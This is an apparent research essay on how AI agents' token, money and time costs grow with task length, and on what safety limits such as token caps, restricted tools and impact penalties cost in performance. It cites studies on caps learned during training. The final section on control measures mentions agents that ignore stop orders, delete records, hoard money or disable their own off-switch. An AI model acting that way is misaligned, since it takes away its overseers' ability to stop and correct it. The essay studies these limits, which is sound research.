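According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, METR's results imply that the 80% time horizon for software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months if the estimate includes Claude Mythos Preview. A horizon that doubles every 4 months grows eightfold in a year. Unless efficiency improves, the number of tokens needed grows by a factor of 4.3 (8^0.7) to 8 over the same period. To keep token use constant, agents would have to halve the tokens they use on a given task every 4 to 5.7 months.

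Efficiency can keep up much more easily if task length grows more slowly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the tasks AI agents could complete, measured on its own cybersecurity tasks, was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it put the doubling time at 4.7 months.

| Doubling time of the horizon | Yearly growth in task length | Yearly growth in tokens needed at constant efficiency |
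|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 2.1 to 2.8 times |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 3.5 to 5.9 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 4.3 to 8 times |

The most recent horizons are the least certain. METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a forum discussion of the benchmark, an apparent METR staff member acknowledges that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is beyond what those tasks can measure accurately, and that too few of them are long. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more.

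The exponent β is also uncertain, because the data behind it pool agents from different dates. Suppose a task that is ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens, so the true β is 1. If an older agent set the record on the short task, and only a newer agent that is twice as efficient can do the long one, the long task will seem to need just five times as many tokens, which gives a β of 0.7. The lower exponent may therefore already include some of the gain in efficiency, and dividing by efficiency again would count that gain twice.

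The calculation also assumes that people give agents the longest tasks the agents can do. Most Claude Code users don't, so efficiency needs to improve much less to keep up with the length of their tasks.

### How fast agents save tokens

McFadyen and colleagues found token savings on familiar tasks that amount to efficiency gains of 2.5 times on hacking puzzles and 1.3 times on software engineering, between models released within about a year of each other. Both gains fall well short of the 4.3 to 8 times that a 4-month doubling would require.

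One comparison in mathematics shows a much larger saving. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Token use therefore fell nearly ninefold in eight months, faster than the calculation requires. But the cost fell only about threefold, so each of the newer model's tokens cost almost three times as much. The comparison also sets a model at high reasoning effort against one at low effort, so it probably overstates the typical gain.

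AISI's own tests provide stronger evidence that efficiency can keep up. AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results are comparable over time, and the cybersecurity horizon still doubled every 4.7 months. If the cap was what limited the models throughout, the number of tokens needed for a given task must have fallen by a factor of 3.5 to 5.9 each year. But many early models probably lacked the skill to succeed even with more tokens, in which case the growth is weaker evidence of improved efficiency.

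Even the newest models seem to lose little from the cap on these tasks. With the cap, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 always completed five of them, and always completed the sixth once AISI removed the cap. These results are hard to reconcile with AISI's comparison of small and large budgets, which reported a two-hour horizon for frontier models under the same cap. The two analyses may have used different models or tasks.

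An agent under a fixed cap can therefore improve quickly while falling further behind an agent with a larger budget, as in AISI's comparison.

### Falling prices and rising bills

Several larger studies measure efficiency in money. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined historical token prices with the number of tokens models used on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Part of this drop came from cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms, which reduce the number of computational operations the same task takes. This estimate is the most relevant to a cap on computation.

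Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI more recently estimated an even faster fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, by a factor of 13 each year since 2023, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. They looked for the cheapest model that could reach each score on five benchmarks, counting both the tokens it used and the price of each token. At the beginning of 2025, OpenAI's o3 reached a certain score on difficult science questions for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about $0.0004 per question.

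The table shows the growth of 4.3 to 8 times a year divided by each of these estimates. This calculation assumes that savings on old tasks carry over to the longest new ones.

| Means | Yearly efficiency gain on a fixed task | Means needed for the longest tasks after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, software engineering | 1.3 times | 3.3 to 6.2 times as much |
| Tokens, hacking puzzles | 2.5 times | 1.7 to 3.2 times as much |
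| Computation | 3 times | 1.4 to 2.7 times as much |
| Money, Gundlach and colleagues | 5 to 10 times | 0.4 to 1.6 times as much |
| Money, Emberson and Roodman | 13 times | 0.3 to 0.6 times as much |

Based on these figures, fixed caps on tokens and computation become more restrictive for the most ambitious users, while a fixed cap on spending may well become less restrictive.

But the last two rows are probably too optimistic. The cheapest way to reach last year's score is often a small new model that can't do this year's longest tasks. Short exam questions are also a poor substitute for a week of programming, and developers may train their models for well-known tests. Emberson and Roodman acknowledge this last problem and note that users don't switch every time a cheaper model appears.

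Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline across the whole market. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. By the central estimate, it did not fall in the last seven months. Zhu withdrew an earlier result on the price per completed task because the data couldn't establish whether that price had fallen. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had applied to every earlier month, so they couldn't show whether a model had come to use fewer tokens.

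According to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*, Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 performs as well as its Fable 5.1 model on much work and costs less per token than Opus 5. The claim doesn't cover how many tokens Opus 5.5 needs to finish a long task.

Meanwhile, the best available performance has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on their benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, even though the questions did not get longer. Developers released bigger models that reasoned at greater length, and each further gain in accuracy took more computation.

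On science questions, about half of the measured progress went along with higher spending, so a developer with a fixed spending limit per run would still have improved, but perhaps only half as fast. In mathematics and software engineering, spending explained much less of the progress. The software result rests on only 19 models, however, and none of these comparisons proves that the extra spending caused the improvement.

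### What agents cost at the limit of their ability

Benchmarks with fixed questions can't show how costs change as tasks get longer. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord tried to work this out from a METR chart that plots time horizons against spending. He divided the cost of a task at an agent's 50% horizon by the hours a human would need, which gives an hourly rate to compare with a software engineer's $120 an hour.

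The hourly rate can rise steeply as an agent approaches its limit. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. Its total cost rose roughly 25 times, from about $10 to $240, for a task less than three times as long. AISI's relation between task length and tokens doesn't show this rise for individual agents because it uses whichever agent's success took the fewest tokens.

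The same numbers look more favourable to restraint when we consider cutting the budget. A 96% cut to GPT-5's budget would shorten its horizon by about 63%, from two hours to 45 minutes, which is a large loss but proportionally much smaller than the cut.

Ord found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, and he considers this moderate evidence that those costs are rising exponentially. He notes that the OpenAI prices in the chart may be several times too high, which would make o3's $350 an hour at its full horizon misleading. He also had only a few models and didn't plot their costs against release dates.

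Epoch AI replied that every model in Ord's comparison was state of the art when it came out, so it can't show how quickly the same work becomes cheaper afterwards. If a task first costs $50,000 and the price falls tenfold each year, it will cost $500 after two years. Epoch AI expects the price to fall by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year, though it warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones may be more brittle than their test scores suggest.

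Ord and Epoch AI mostly answer different questions. A company that always wants the newest agent to do the hardest job it can manage should worry about Ord's hourly costs. Epoch AI's argument is more relevant if the company can wait a year or keeps giving agents the same kind of job.

Failed attempts also add to the cost of each success. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, a forum post, models how this cost rises with task length. Suppose each attempt costs $10 per hour of human work and the agent succeeds at half of all two-hour tasks. An attempt then costs $20, and a success takes two attempts on average, so each success costs $40. On eight-hour tasks, an attempt costs $80. If the risk of failure is the same in every hour, one attempt in 16 succeeds, and each success costs $1,280. If the risk declines over the task as Gus Hamilton found in METR's data, about one in five succeeds, and each success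 costs about $390.

An agent with an eight-hour horizon would bring that down to $160, even if it used as many tokens per attempt. Studies that count only the tokens in successful attempts leave out this saving. The saving helps a customer with a limited total budget, but it doesn't help an agent fit a single attempt under a cap. Someone also has to recognise which attempt succeeded, and according to the post, human checking will probably cost more than computation on complex tasks.

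Recent results suggest much lower hourly costs than Ord's, at least for some programming. Epoch AI and METR built MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an agent has to recreate a whole program without seeing its source code. The new program must match the original's output exactly, including on hidden tests. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that Claude Opus 4.7 solved one task in 14 hours for $251. METR and Epoch AI believe the task would take a human between 2 and 17 weeks. If the human worked 40 hours a week, the agent's cost would be between $0.37 and $3.14 per hour of human work.

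This is a single success, and the wide range for human time makes the hourly cost uncertain. An exact target to match probably makes it easier for an agent to work alone than on most projects. The reply in *You're gonna need a bigger boat* says that MirrorCode was less representative of METR's existing tasks than its designers had hoped. Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score, 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks.

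MirrorCode also illustrates how quickly a spending cap can become too low. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, earlier programming benchmarks often limited spending to between $1 and $10 per task, while one MirrorCode run cost $2,600. A $10 cap would have stopped even the $251 run long before the end. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, two weeks of human work would cost $9,600, so the cap would have blocked a very profitable task that needed less than 3% of that amount.

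Giving an agent a larger budget isn't always worthwhile. METR measures how much an agent can spend before human labour becomes better value (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric*). It gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up an already highly optimised program. By METR's very uncertain estimate, human experts would cost about $2,500 for each percentage point of improvement. Human labour became better value once the models had spent between $0 and $3,300. On this task, a customer would have lost nothing by capping spending at $3,300, because any more money would have been better spent on human experts.

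### Which limits falling prices loosen

A cap in dollars can loosen when token prices fall, even if nobody changes the cap. Latent Space (2026) reported that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July 2026, so an agent with $10 to spend on Luna could buy five times as many tokens as before. The price cut would not have loosened a cap set in tokens.

That is convenient if the cap was meant to control spending. But if the developer meant it to limit how long the agent could run unsupervised, they would have had to lower it to $2 to keep the same protection. Cuts of this size are unusual for a model already on sale. Zhu found that the prices of such models fell by only about 7% a year, so a dollar cap loosens mainly when a developer switches to a newer model.

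Token prices may also stop falling for a while. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. If that continued, a dollar cap would become tighter just as people wanted to assign longer tasks.

Time limits fall somewhere in between. OpenAI introduced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that it says responds up to 2.5 times faster, at twice the price, with no loss of intelligence. If this is right, customers who can afford the faster version could get more work from an agent before a two-hour deadline.

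Lower prices and faster service don't help an agent that lacks a permission it needs. They also don't help an agent that is limited in how many changes it can make to its environment, unless it finds a way to do the task with fewer changes. Cheaper tokens may make these limits more noticeable, because an agent that can afford longer tasks will run into them more often.

### A cost that peaks and then falls

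The cost of safety may rise and then fall. In *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt compares the investment needed to keep a technology safe with the investment in making it more capable. Some problems have a lasting solution, such as fire-resistant materials, which also work in larger buildings. Others, like computer security, need continuing work because each advance gives attackers new opportunities. Many technologies combine the two, with a large initial expense followed by a smaller one that continues indefinitely.

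The safety tax, meaning safety spending as a share of capability spending, can rise and then fall while safety spending keeps growing. In an invented example, a developer who has spent $100 million on capability needs $10 million for safety, a tax of 10%. At $1 billion, new dangers raise the safety cost to $300 million, or 30%. By $10 billion, researchers have solved the worst problems, and safety costs $1 billion, or 10% again.

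Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, argues that the most dangerous period probably comes when AI systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, and he expects the share of effort required for safety to peak then. AI could change this path by automating research. If it speeds up safety research enough, much better tools for controlling later systems may exist by the time those systems emerge.

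His tax measures investment in safety, not the performance an agent loses to a limit. A developer could spend 30% of its budget on safety research without limits causing its agents to fail any tasks, while another could spend almost nothing but impose a token cap so low that its agents fail half of theirs. Spending and lost performance can even move in opposite directions, for example if spending more on secure test environments lets a developer safely give its agents wider permissions.

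Performance lost to a token cap could still follow a similar curve. Suppose the longest tasks would need 4.3 times as many tokens each year if efficiency stayed the same, but agents become 2.5 times as efficient each year. After three years, these tasks need about five times as many tokens as at the start. If they then stop getting longer, perhaps because companies prefer to check the work before it goes any further, continued efficiency gains at the same rate bring token use back to its original level in less than two years. The horizon data don't show when tasks might stop getting longer, and AISI's estimates of the doubling time have been getting shorter.

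## What training under a fixed limit does to an agent

Most of the experiments described so far limited a finished model, so removing the limit restored all its abilities. A limit during training can have a lasting effect, because the model learns to reason in a way that suits the limit. Developers often cap answer length in training to save computation, so researchers can study what happens when these models are later allowed longer answers.

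### How a cap shapes what a model learns

Developers train many reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several answers to each problem, and any answer that reaches the length limit is cut off. A program scores correct, finished answers 1 and all others 0. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

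Suppose a model writes eight answers under a cap of 4,000 tokens. Two are correct and finish in time, while the other six reach the cap. The average score is 0.25. A common training method called GRPO subtracts this average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which is about 0.43 here:

weight of a correct answer = (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43 ≈ +1.7

weight of a cut-off answer = (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43 ≈ −0.6.

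Some of the six answers that reached the cap might have been right with another 1,000 tokens, but training discourages them as much as it would a wrong answer. If all eight answers reach the cap, they all score 0, so none beats the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

### Better within the cap, worse beyond it

In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models in this way on competition mathematics. They chose caps that would cut off many answers: 4,000 or 8,000 tokens for Qwen3.5-4B, and 1,000 or 2,000 for Gemma4-E2B and Nemotron-3-Nano-4B. They trained each pairing of model and cap three times with different random seeds, then compared the trained models with the same models before this training on 60 AIME problems.

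The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B.

| Tokens allowed in the test | Base model | Trained under a 4,000-token cap | Trained under an 8,000-token cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1.1% | 35.9% | 24.3% |
| 8,000 | 7.8% | 44.3% | 50.2% |
| 16,000 | 38.9% | 47.6% | 53.7% |
| 32,000 | 65.6% | 48.1% | 53.7% |
| 64,000 | 78.3% | 48.1% | 53.7% |

The model trained under a 4,000-token cap beats the base model by 34.8 points at that limit but trails it by 30.2 points when both are allowed 64,000 tokens. It hardly uses the extra tokens, averaging about 5,000 per answer compared with 27,000 for the base model. Zavidnyi and colleagues call this effect budget internalization.

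All 18 runs showed the same reversal, with models improving at their training caps and getting worse when allowed more tokens. Gemma gained 11 to 15 points at its training caps and lost 21 to 25 with 16,000 tokens. Nemotron gained 13 to 23 points and lost 13 to 25. The reversal also appeared when the researchers replaced the mathematics with 15,000 puzzles of 104 kinds, though they did only one such run per model. In its puzzle run, Qwen gained 31.1 points at 4,000 tokens and lost 25.0 at 64,000.

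These results can support both views of restraint. Under a 4,000-token cap, the base model's score falls from 78 points to 1. Training under the cap reduces that loss to 42 points, so an agent can learn to work within a limit. But if the developer later lifts the cap, the base model returns to 78 points, while the trained model remains 30 points below that.

Raising the allowance from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens adds only 12 points for the trained model, compared with 77 for the base model. A developer who tests only the trained model could therefore miss the remaining loss and conclude that a higher cap is hardly worth having. The gain from raising a cap, measured on a model trained under it, can greatly understate how much the limit reduces performance.

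The base model is also an imperfect comparison. To isolate the effect of the cap, researchers would need a model with the same extra training in mathematics but a cap it almost never reached. If that model did better than the base model, the cap lowers the score by more than 30 points, and if it did worse, part of the loss comes from the training itself.

### Science and programming problems

The loss was much smaller on other subjects. Zavidnyi and colleagues also tested the mathematics-trained models on GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. With 64,000 tokens, Qwen trained under the 8,000-token cap scored 2.2 points below the base model on GPQA and 1.0 point below it on LiveCodeBench. Its answers averaged 4,600 tokens instead of 11,200 on GPQA and 8,300 instead of 38,300 on LiveCodeBench. The tighter 4,000-token cap lowered scores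 by about 9 points on each test. Nemotron trained under a 2,000-token cap scored 4 points above its base model on GPQA.

The programming result may look better than it is. Even at 64,000 tokens, the limit cut off 45% of the base model's answers, so a higher limit might have widened the gap. On GPQA, the base model nearly always finished, and its accuracy barely rose beyond 32,000 tokens.

A trained limit thus reduces accuracy only slightly when most of the work fits within it. Suppose a customer gives a mix of problems to the model trained under the 8,000-token cap and allows it 64,000 tokens per problem. If a tenth of the problems resemble AIME and the rest resemble GPQA, the model answers about 4 fewer per 100 correctly than the base model would. If half resemble AIME, it answers about 13 fewer correctly.

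### Attempts to recover the lost accuracy

Zavidnyi and colleagues tested whether the trained model could still reason at length and had only learned to stop early. They deleted the final answer and the marker that ends the reasoning, added the word "Wait", and let the model continue, up to four times per problem. With a 64,000-token limit, accuracy stayed the same on AIME and rose by 2.7 points on GPQA and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench. They conclude that training had compressed the model's reasoning. However, the method added fewer than 3,000 tokens per answer, while the base model used about 22,000 more than the trained one on AIME. A better way of prolonging the reasoning might recover more.

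They also cut off the base model's reasoning at about 4,000 tokens and asked for an answer immediately. Its accuracy on GPQA rose from 4.0% to 60.3%, close to the 67.2% of the model trained under that limit, so most of the benefit of training on science questions came from answering in time. On AIME, the same cutoff raised accuracy only from 0.6% to 9.4%, far below the trained model's 35.9%, so there the trained model must have learned shorter ways to solve problems.

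Telling the base model that it had a budget of 4,000 tokens had little effect, and it still averaged 23,400 on AIME. A version trained with stated budgets did shorten its answers, from 5,600 tokens to 2,500, but its accuracy fell from 52.2% to 38.3%.

The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time, using Qwen with an 8,000-token cap. The table gives the difference from the base model on AIME.

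| Training | At 8,000 tokens | At 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +41.3 points | −22.3 points |
| Extra penalty for answers that approach the cap | +35.0 | −28.8 |
| Leave cut-off answers out of the learning step | +29.2 | −19.1 |
| Ask for a final answer at the cap and score it | −2.2 | −1.6 |
| Strong anchoring to the base model | +23.2 | −8.6 |
| Easier problems | +11.6 | −6.8 |

None of these changes kept both the full gain within the cap and the base model's performance beyond it. Anchoring penalizes the model more the further its word choices move from the base model's. Strong anchoring lost 18 points at 8,000 tokens and recovered 14 at 64,000. Anchoring a tenth as strong made almost no difference at 64,000.

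*Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026), which trained a model to keep within a token budget, reports a similar trade-off. A weaker anchor helped the model give properly formatted answers at very short lengths, but its performance fell slightly more when the budget was large. A developer can therefore use anchoring to favor performance under either today's cap or a higher one, but has to choose before training.

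### How often the cap cuts answers off

The loss beyond the cap seems to depend largely on how many training answers the cap cuts off. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen under the same 8,000-token cap on three sets of mathematics problems. Before training, the cap would have cut off 24% of Qwen's answers to the easiest set, GSM8K, and the later loss at 64,000 tokens was 6.8 points. The corresponding figures were 79% and 22.3 points on the main training set, and 99% and 24.2 points on the hardest set.

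The loss may have grown so little between 79% and 99% because the model learns nothing from a problem when every answer reaches the cap. The three sets also differ in difficulty, so cut-offs may not explain the whole pattern.

Another experiment compared training on short answers with training on cut-off ones. The researchers trained Qwen to imitate its own correct answers of roughly 4,000 tokens or fewer, instead of using reinforcement learning. Trained only on answers that had ended naturally, the model scored 4.3 points above the base model at 64,000 tokens, a difference small enough to be chance. Trained on longer answers cut off at roughly 4,000 tokens and completed with a quick final answer, it scored 38.4 points below the base model. Short examples alone did no harm, but they brought no gain at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens.

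These results suggest that the harm from a trained limit also depends on whether agents' efficiency keeps up with longer tasks. A fixed cap should do less harm if better agents finish more of their training tasks within it, and more harm if longer tasks lead to more cut-offs.

The order of tasks also matters. An agent that trains on short tasks and later receives long ones may keep most of its ability to reason at length, as Qwen did after training on GSM8K. If it instead trains on long tasks under a tight cap, it may test well at that cap but perform worse than expected as soon as the cap is raised.

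### Teaching a model to keep to a stated length

A model can also learn to follow whatever length the user asks for. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems that ended with an instruction to think for a certain number of tokens, between 100 and 4,000. The reward was

reward = 1 if correct, otherwise 0 − 0.0003 × distance from the requested length,

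with the second term subtracted in both cases. A correct answer that missed the target by 1,000 tokens therefore earned 0.7. In another version, the stated length was only a maximum. There a correct answer of exactly that length earned 0.5, and a shorter one earned more.

The model learned to stay close to the requested length, missing it by about 3% on average in mathematics and by 20 to 40% on other subjects. At most lengths, it did much better than a model whose reasoning was cut short. Aggarwal and Welleck also compared it with a model trained under the same 4,000-token limit but without length instructions. Averaged over several mathematics tests, the version given a maximum length matched this model, and the version given exact lengths did about 1% worse.

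The results on AIME look less favourable. The original model, trained with up to 24,000 tokens, solved 40.2% of the 2024 problems. After further training with a 4,000-token limit it solved 32.1%, and a version also trained to respect a maximum length solved 27.3%. Different allowances in the test may explain part of the drop, but the pattern fits budget internalization. A comparison that starts from the 32.1% leaves out 8.1 of the 12.9 percentage points lost.

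Stricter obedience to length limits also seems to reduce performance. After 500 more training steps, the model kept to the requested lengths more consistently but did slightly worse when they were long. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that it had become less likely to exceed the target on difficult problems.

According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), the Korean company Naver has since used the method to train a commercial model, with the same rewards and with budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. Zavidnyi and colleagues think training a model on several budgets is a promising way to keep it from internalizing a single one, but they have not tested this.

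### Larger models and tool calls

*ThinkPrune*, by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), comes closest to comparing model sizes. They further trained models that already reasoned at length, giving no reward to any answer that ran past a token cap. Some models trained under a 2,000-token cap from the start, while others trained under caps of 4,000, 3,000 and then 2,000 tokens. In tests, every model could use up to about 32,000 tokens.

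The table compares two models that had both been through reinforcement learning before. The percentages in brackets are relative losses.

| | DeepScaleR-1.5B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on four tests before the cap | 65.7% | 85.6% |
| Loss after tightening the cap gradually | 2.5 points (3.8%) | 3.2 points (3.7%) |
| Loss after going straight to 2,000 tokens | 4.0 points (6.1%) | 2.9 points (3.4%) |
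| Loss on AIME, gradual | 3.8 points (9.4%) | 6.3 points (8.0%) |
| Loss on AIME, straight to 2,000 tokens | 7.0 points (17.4%) | 5.5 points (7.0%) |

The larger model has the smaller relative loss in every row, but its absolute loss is smaller in some rows and larger in others. Even the relative losses are weak evidence, because the way Hou and colleagues selected the models partly determined them. From each training run, they kept the version with the shortest answers among those that had lost no more than a tenth of their accuracy on earlier AIME problems.

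The reduction in answer length within that tolerance is therefore more informative. Gradually tightening the limit shortened answers by 49% for QwQ-32B and 43% for DeepScaleR-1.5B. This slightly favours the view that more capable models lose less from restraint, but two models with different training histories can't establish a trend. The answers of a third model, which had learned to reason only by imitation, shrank by 65% and became slightly more accurate, so earlier training may matter more than size.

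QwQ-32B also kept much more of its ability than Qwen3.5-4B did. After training directly under a 4,000-token cap, it still used about 8,800 tokens on the average AIME problem and lost only 2.5 points. Its size could be the reason, but there are simpler explanations. Before training, its answers to AIME problems were about half as long as Qwen3.5-4B's, so the cap probably cut off fewer of them. The selection rule also excluded any version that had lost a lot of accuracy.

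For agents, limits on tool calls are more relevant than limits on the length of mathematical answers. *OTC* (2025) rewards a model for reaching a correct answer with few calls, and reports up to 68.3% fewer calls at similar accuracy. *AdaTIR* (2026) found that this method reduced the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, in one case by 14.2%. Its own method, which accounts for problem difficulty, reduced calls by 44.4% on AIME problems and raised accuracy by 6.6 points. But each model in this comparison could make at most one call per problem, so it did not test agents that make hundreds.

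A penalty can also train the wrong behavior if every training task needs a tool, or if none does. *Synthesize and Reward* therefore includes tasks for which the right number of calls is zero, and on those tasks it rewards the model only if it makes none. Its main penalty counts individual calls instead of steps, so a model that correctly makes three calls at once isn't penalized as if two were unnecessary.

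*Kimi K2.5* (2026) is a technical report by the Chinese company Moonshot AI on a much larger model, which has one trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active at a time, according to its model card. The report describes "length-overfitting", in which a model trained under a tight budget fails to make good use of a larger budget. Moonshot's solution, Toggle, alternates between training with a budget and training without one. This shortened the model's output by 25 to 30% with little or no loss of performance.

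Toggle is the most promising sign that a developer can train a model to use less without losing the benefit of a larger budget later. It also required much smaller reductions than the caps in *Budget Internalization*, which shortened Qwen's answers to AIME problems by up to 82%. The figures for Toggle don't show how much a fixed cap alone would have hurt the performance of a model this size.

### Testing the effect in frontier agents

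Zavidnyi and colleagues tested models with about four or five billion active parameters, mostly on mathematics, using one family of training methods. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a frontier agent. Larger models may lose less because they find short solutions more easily, or they may lose more because they have more long reasoning to lose.

Researchers introduced the caps to save computation, and none of the experiments here tested whether an agent would acquire less money, access or computing power. Shorter reasoning carried over from mathematics to science and programming, but that is not evidence that an agent trained to write less would also ask for fewer permissions.

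A limit that persists after training could improve safety, because the agent might still use resources sparingly if the software that enforces the cap failed. But this would not be guaranteed. The model trained under a 4,000-token cap exceeded that length in 22% of its answers to AIME problems, and QwQ-32B far exceeded its cap on hard ones.

A frontier developer could test all this with a variant of the experiment on token budgets proposed earlier, using several sizes of one model family and training four versions of each on the same agent tasks:

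- one with a cap so high that the agent almost never reaches it
- one with the same fixed cap for every size of model
- one with a cap adjusted so that it cuts off the same share of attempts at every size
- one with many different budgets, each stated at the start of the task.

The tasks should involve real tool use, and the caps should cover tool calls and spending as well as tokens. The developer would then test every version at its training cap and at caps several times higher, and measure how much worse each performs than the version trained with the very high cap.

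If larger models lost less performance even when the cap cut off the same share of attempts, greater capability would itself reduce the loss from a trained limit. If they lost less only under the fixed cap, the reason would be that they finished more tasks before reaching it, and longer tasks could cancel that advantage. If the version trained with many budgets performed comparably at every budget, developers could train agents to be economical without deciding in advance how large a budget later tasks will need.

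## Limits on permissions, side effects and continued operation

An agent can stay within its token budget and still delete a company's records or keep working after someone tells it to stop. Developers who want to prevent accidents therefore also limit what an agent may access, how much it may change and whether it may resist interruption. A developer can raise a token cap by any amount, but usually either grants a permission or withholds it, and side effects have no obvious unit of measurement.

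### Permissions

Removing a permission makes little difference if the agent can do the same thing another way. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) took tools away from two coding agents, Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6) and OpenAI's Codex CLI (running GPT-5.5). They tested each agent with three sets of tools: its usual tools for reading, searching and editing files; a command line and no editing tools; and a single tool that ran whatever code the agent wrote. With each set, the agent attempted 93 self-contained computing tasks and 100 repairs to existing software, three times each.

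The table compares the single tool with the cheaper of the other two arrangements.

| | Change in tasks passed | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, computing tasks | 0.0 points | −24.6% |
| Codex, computing tasks | +2.5 points | −6.7% |
| Claude Code, software repairs | −1.7 points | +14.4% |
| Codex, software repairs | +0.3 points | −19.9% |

None of the changes in the number of tasks passed is statistically significant, and among the changes in spending, only the two largest savings are. Yang and colleagues say that costs swing by 20 to 40%, but their spending figures range only from a saving of about 25% to an increase of 14%. The 40% matches the rise in the number of tokens Claude Code wrote on repairs.

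Codex saved money on repairs partly because it could combine several lookups in one script, which cut its tool calls from about 23 per task to 17. Claude Code had to write a script for every edit, which took more tokens. But on repairs Claude Code completed under every arrangement, the single tool raised spending by only about 4%, so most of the extra cost came from repairs it failed under at least one arrangement.

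This restriction barely reduced the work the agents completed, but it also took away very little, because both agents could still run code, and code can read, search and edit files. Most safety limits do remove an ability. An agent without internet access can't download a missing software library, though a very capable one might write the missing part itself. An agent without authority to spend money can't pay an invoice, however capable it is. Skill can therefore make up for some missing permissions but not others, and those that carry legal or financial authority are probably the hardest to replace.

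Yang and colleagues tested one model per agent, so their results don't show whether restrictions reduce a stronger model's performance less. Earlier work they review suggests that they might. In 2024, SWE-agent solved 10.7 percentage points more problems with purpose-built tools than with a plain command line. A later program of about 100 lines, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line and solves more than 74% of a similar set. Newer models seem to need the special tools less, which supports the view that restraint reduces performance less as models improve. But the two systems differ in more than their models, and mini-SWE-agent never had the special tools, so there is no comparison of its performance with and without them. A proper test would give several generations of one model the same tasks with and without an ability such as internet access.

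### Side effects

Attainable utility preservation, an impact penalty that Alex Turner developed, doesn't need a list of forbidden side effects. It penalizes an agent for changing its own ability to achieve some other goal, called the auxiliary goal. The agent maximises

task reward − λ × |Q(a) − Q(∅)| ÷ Q(∅).

Here Q(a) is how well the agent could achieve the auxiliary goal after taking action a, if it acted as well as possible from then on. Q(∅) is the same quantity after doing nothing for one step. The auxiliary goal can be as simple as staying switched on. An agent that hoards money or disables its off-switch becomes better able to stay on, so it receives a penalty, even though the formula contains no information about human values.

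Comparing each action with a single step of inaction can miss delayed effects. In an example from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), an agent will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Disabling the switch in the first step is compared with waiting one step, after which the agent could still disable it, so the measured change is only 1. Comparing it with shutdown would give 1 ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later. At γ = 0.99 this is 100, so the one-step comparison misses 99% of the effect. One remedy is to simulate both choices further into the future.

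Turner found another weakness that gets worse as agents improve. He had suggested using the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal, because an agent might otherwise become much better at its task without becoming measurably better at staying on. But Q(∅) is in the denominator. The better the agent could do anyway, the smaller the penalty for a given gain, and Turner expects the last gains to be the ones that take power away from people. He therefore proposed dividing by what the agent would give up by doing nothing:

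penalty = λ × max(V(a) − V(∅), 0) ÷ (V* − Q(∅)).

V(a) is how well the agent could do at its task from the next step onwards if it acts, and V(∅) is how well it could do from then if it does nothing. V* is how well it could do from its current position. The new formula ignores reward that the agent earns immediately and no longer penalizes the agent for becoming less able.

The table uses invented numbers. It assumes that the action is the best one available, that it earns nothing immediately and that future rewards count in full. The agent then declines the action if the penalty exceeds the rise in attainable value.

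| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attainable value after doing nothing | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Attainable value after the action | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Original penalty | 0.20 × λ | 0.04 × λ |
| λ needed to prevent the action | over 0.50 | over 0.95 |
| Rescaled penalty | λ | λ |
| λ needed to prevent the action | over 0.10 | over 0.04 |

With the original formula, a developer would have to almost double λ to restrain the stronger agent. With the rescaled formula, any λ that stops the weaker agent also stops the stronger one. However, the rescaled penalty is just as high when the agent's best action is harmless. By declining, the stronger agent gives up at most 0.04 on this scale, compared with 0.10 for the weaker agent. In money, the stronger agent's loss could still be larger if it does more valuable work.

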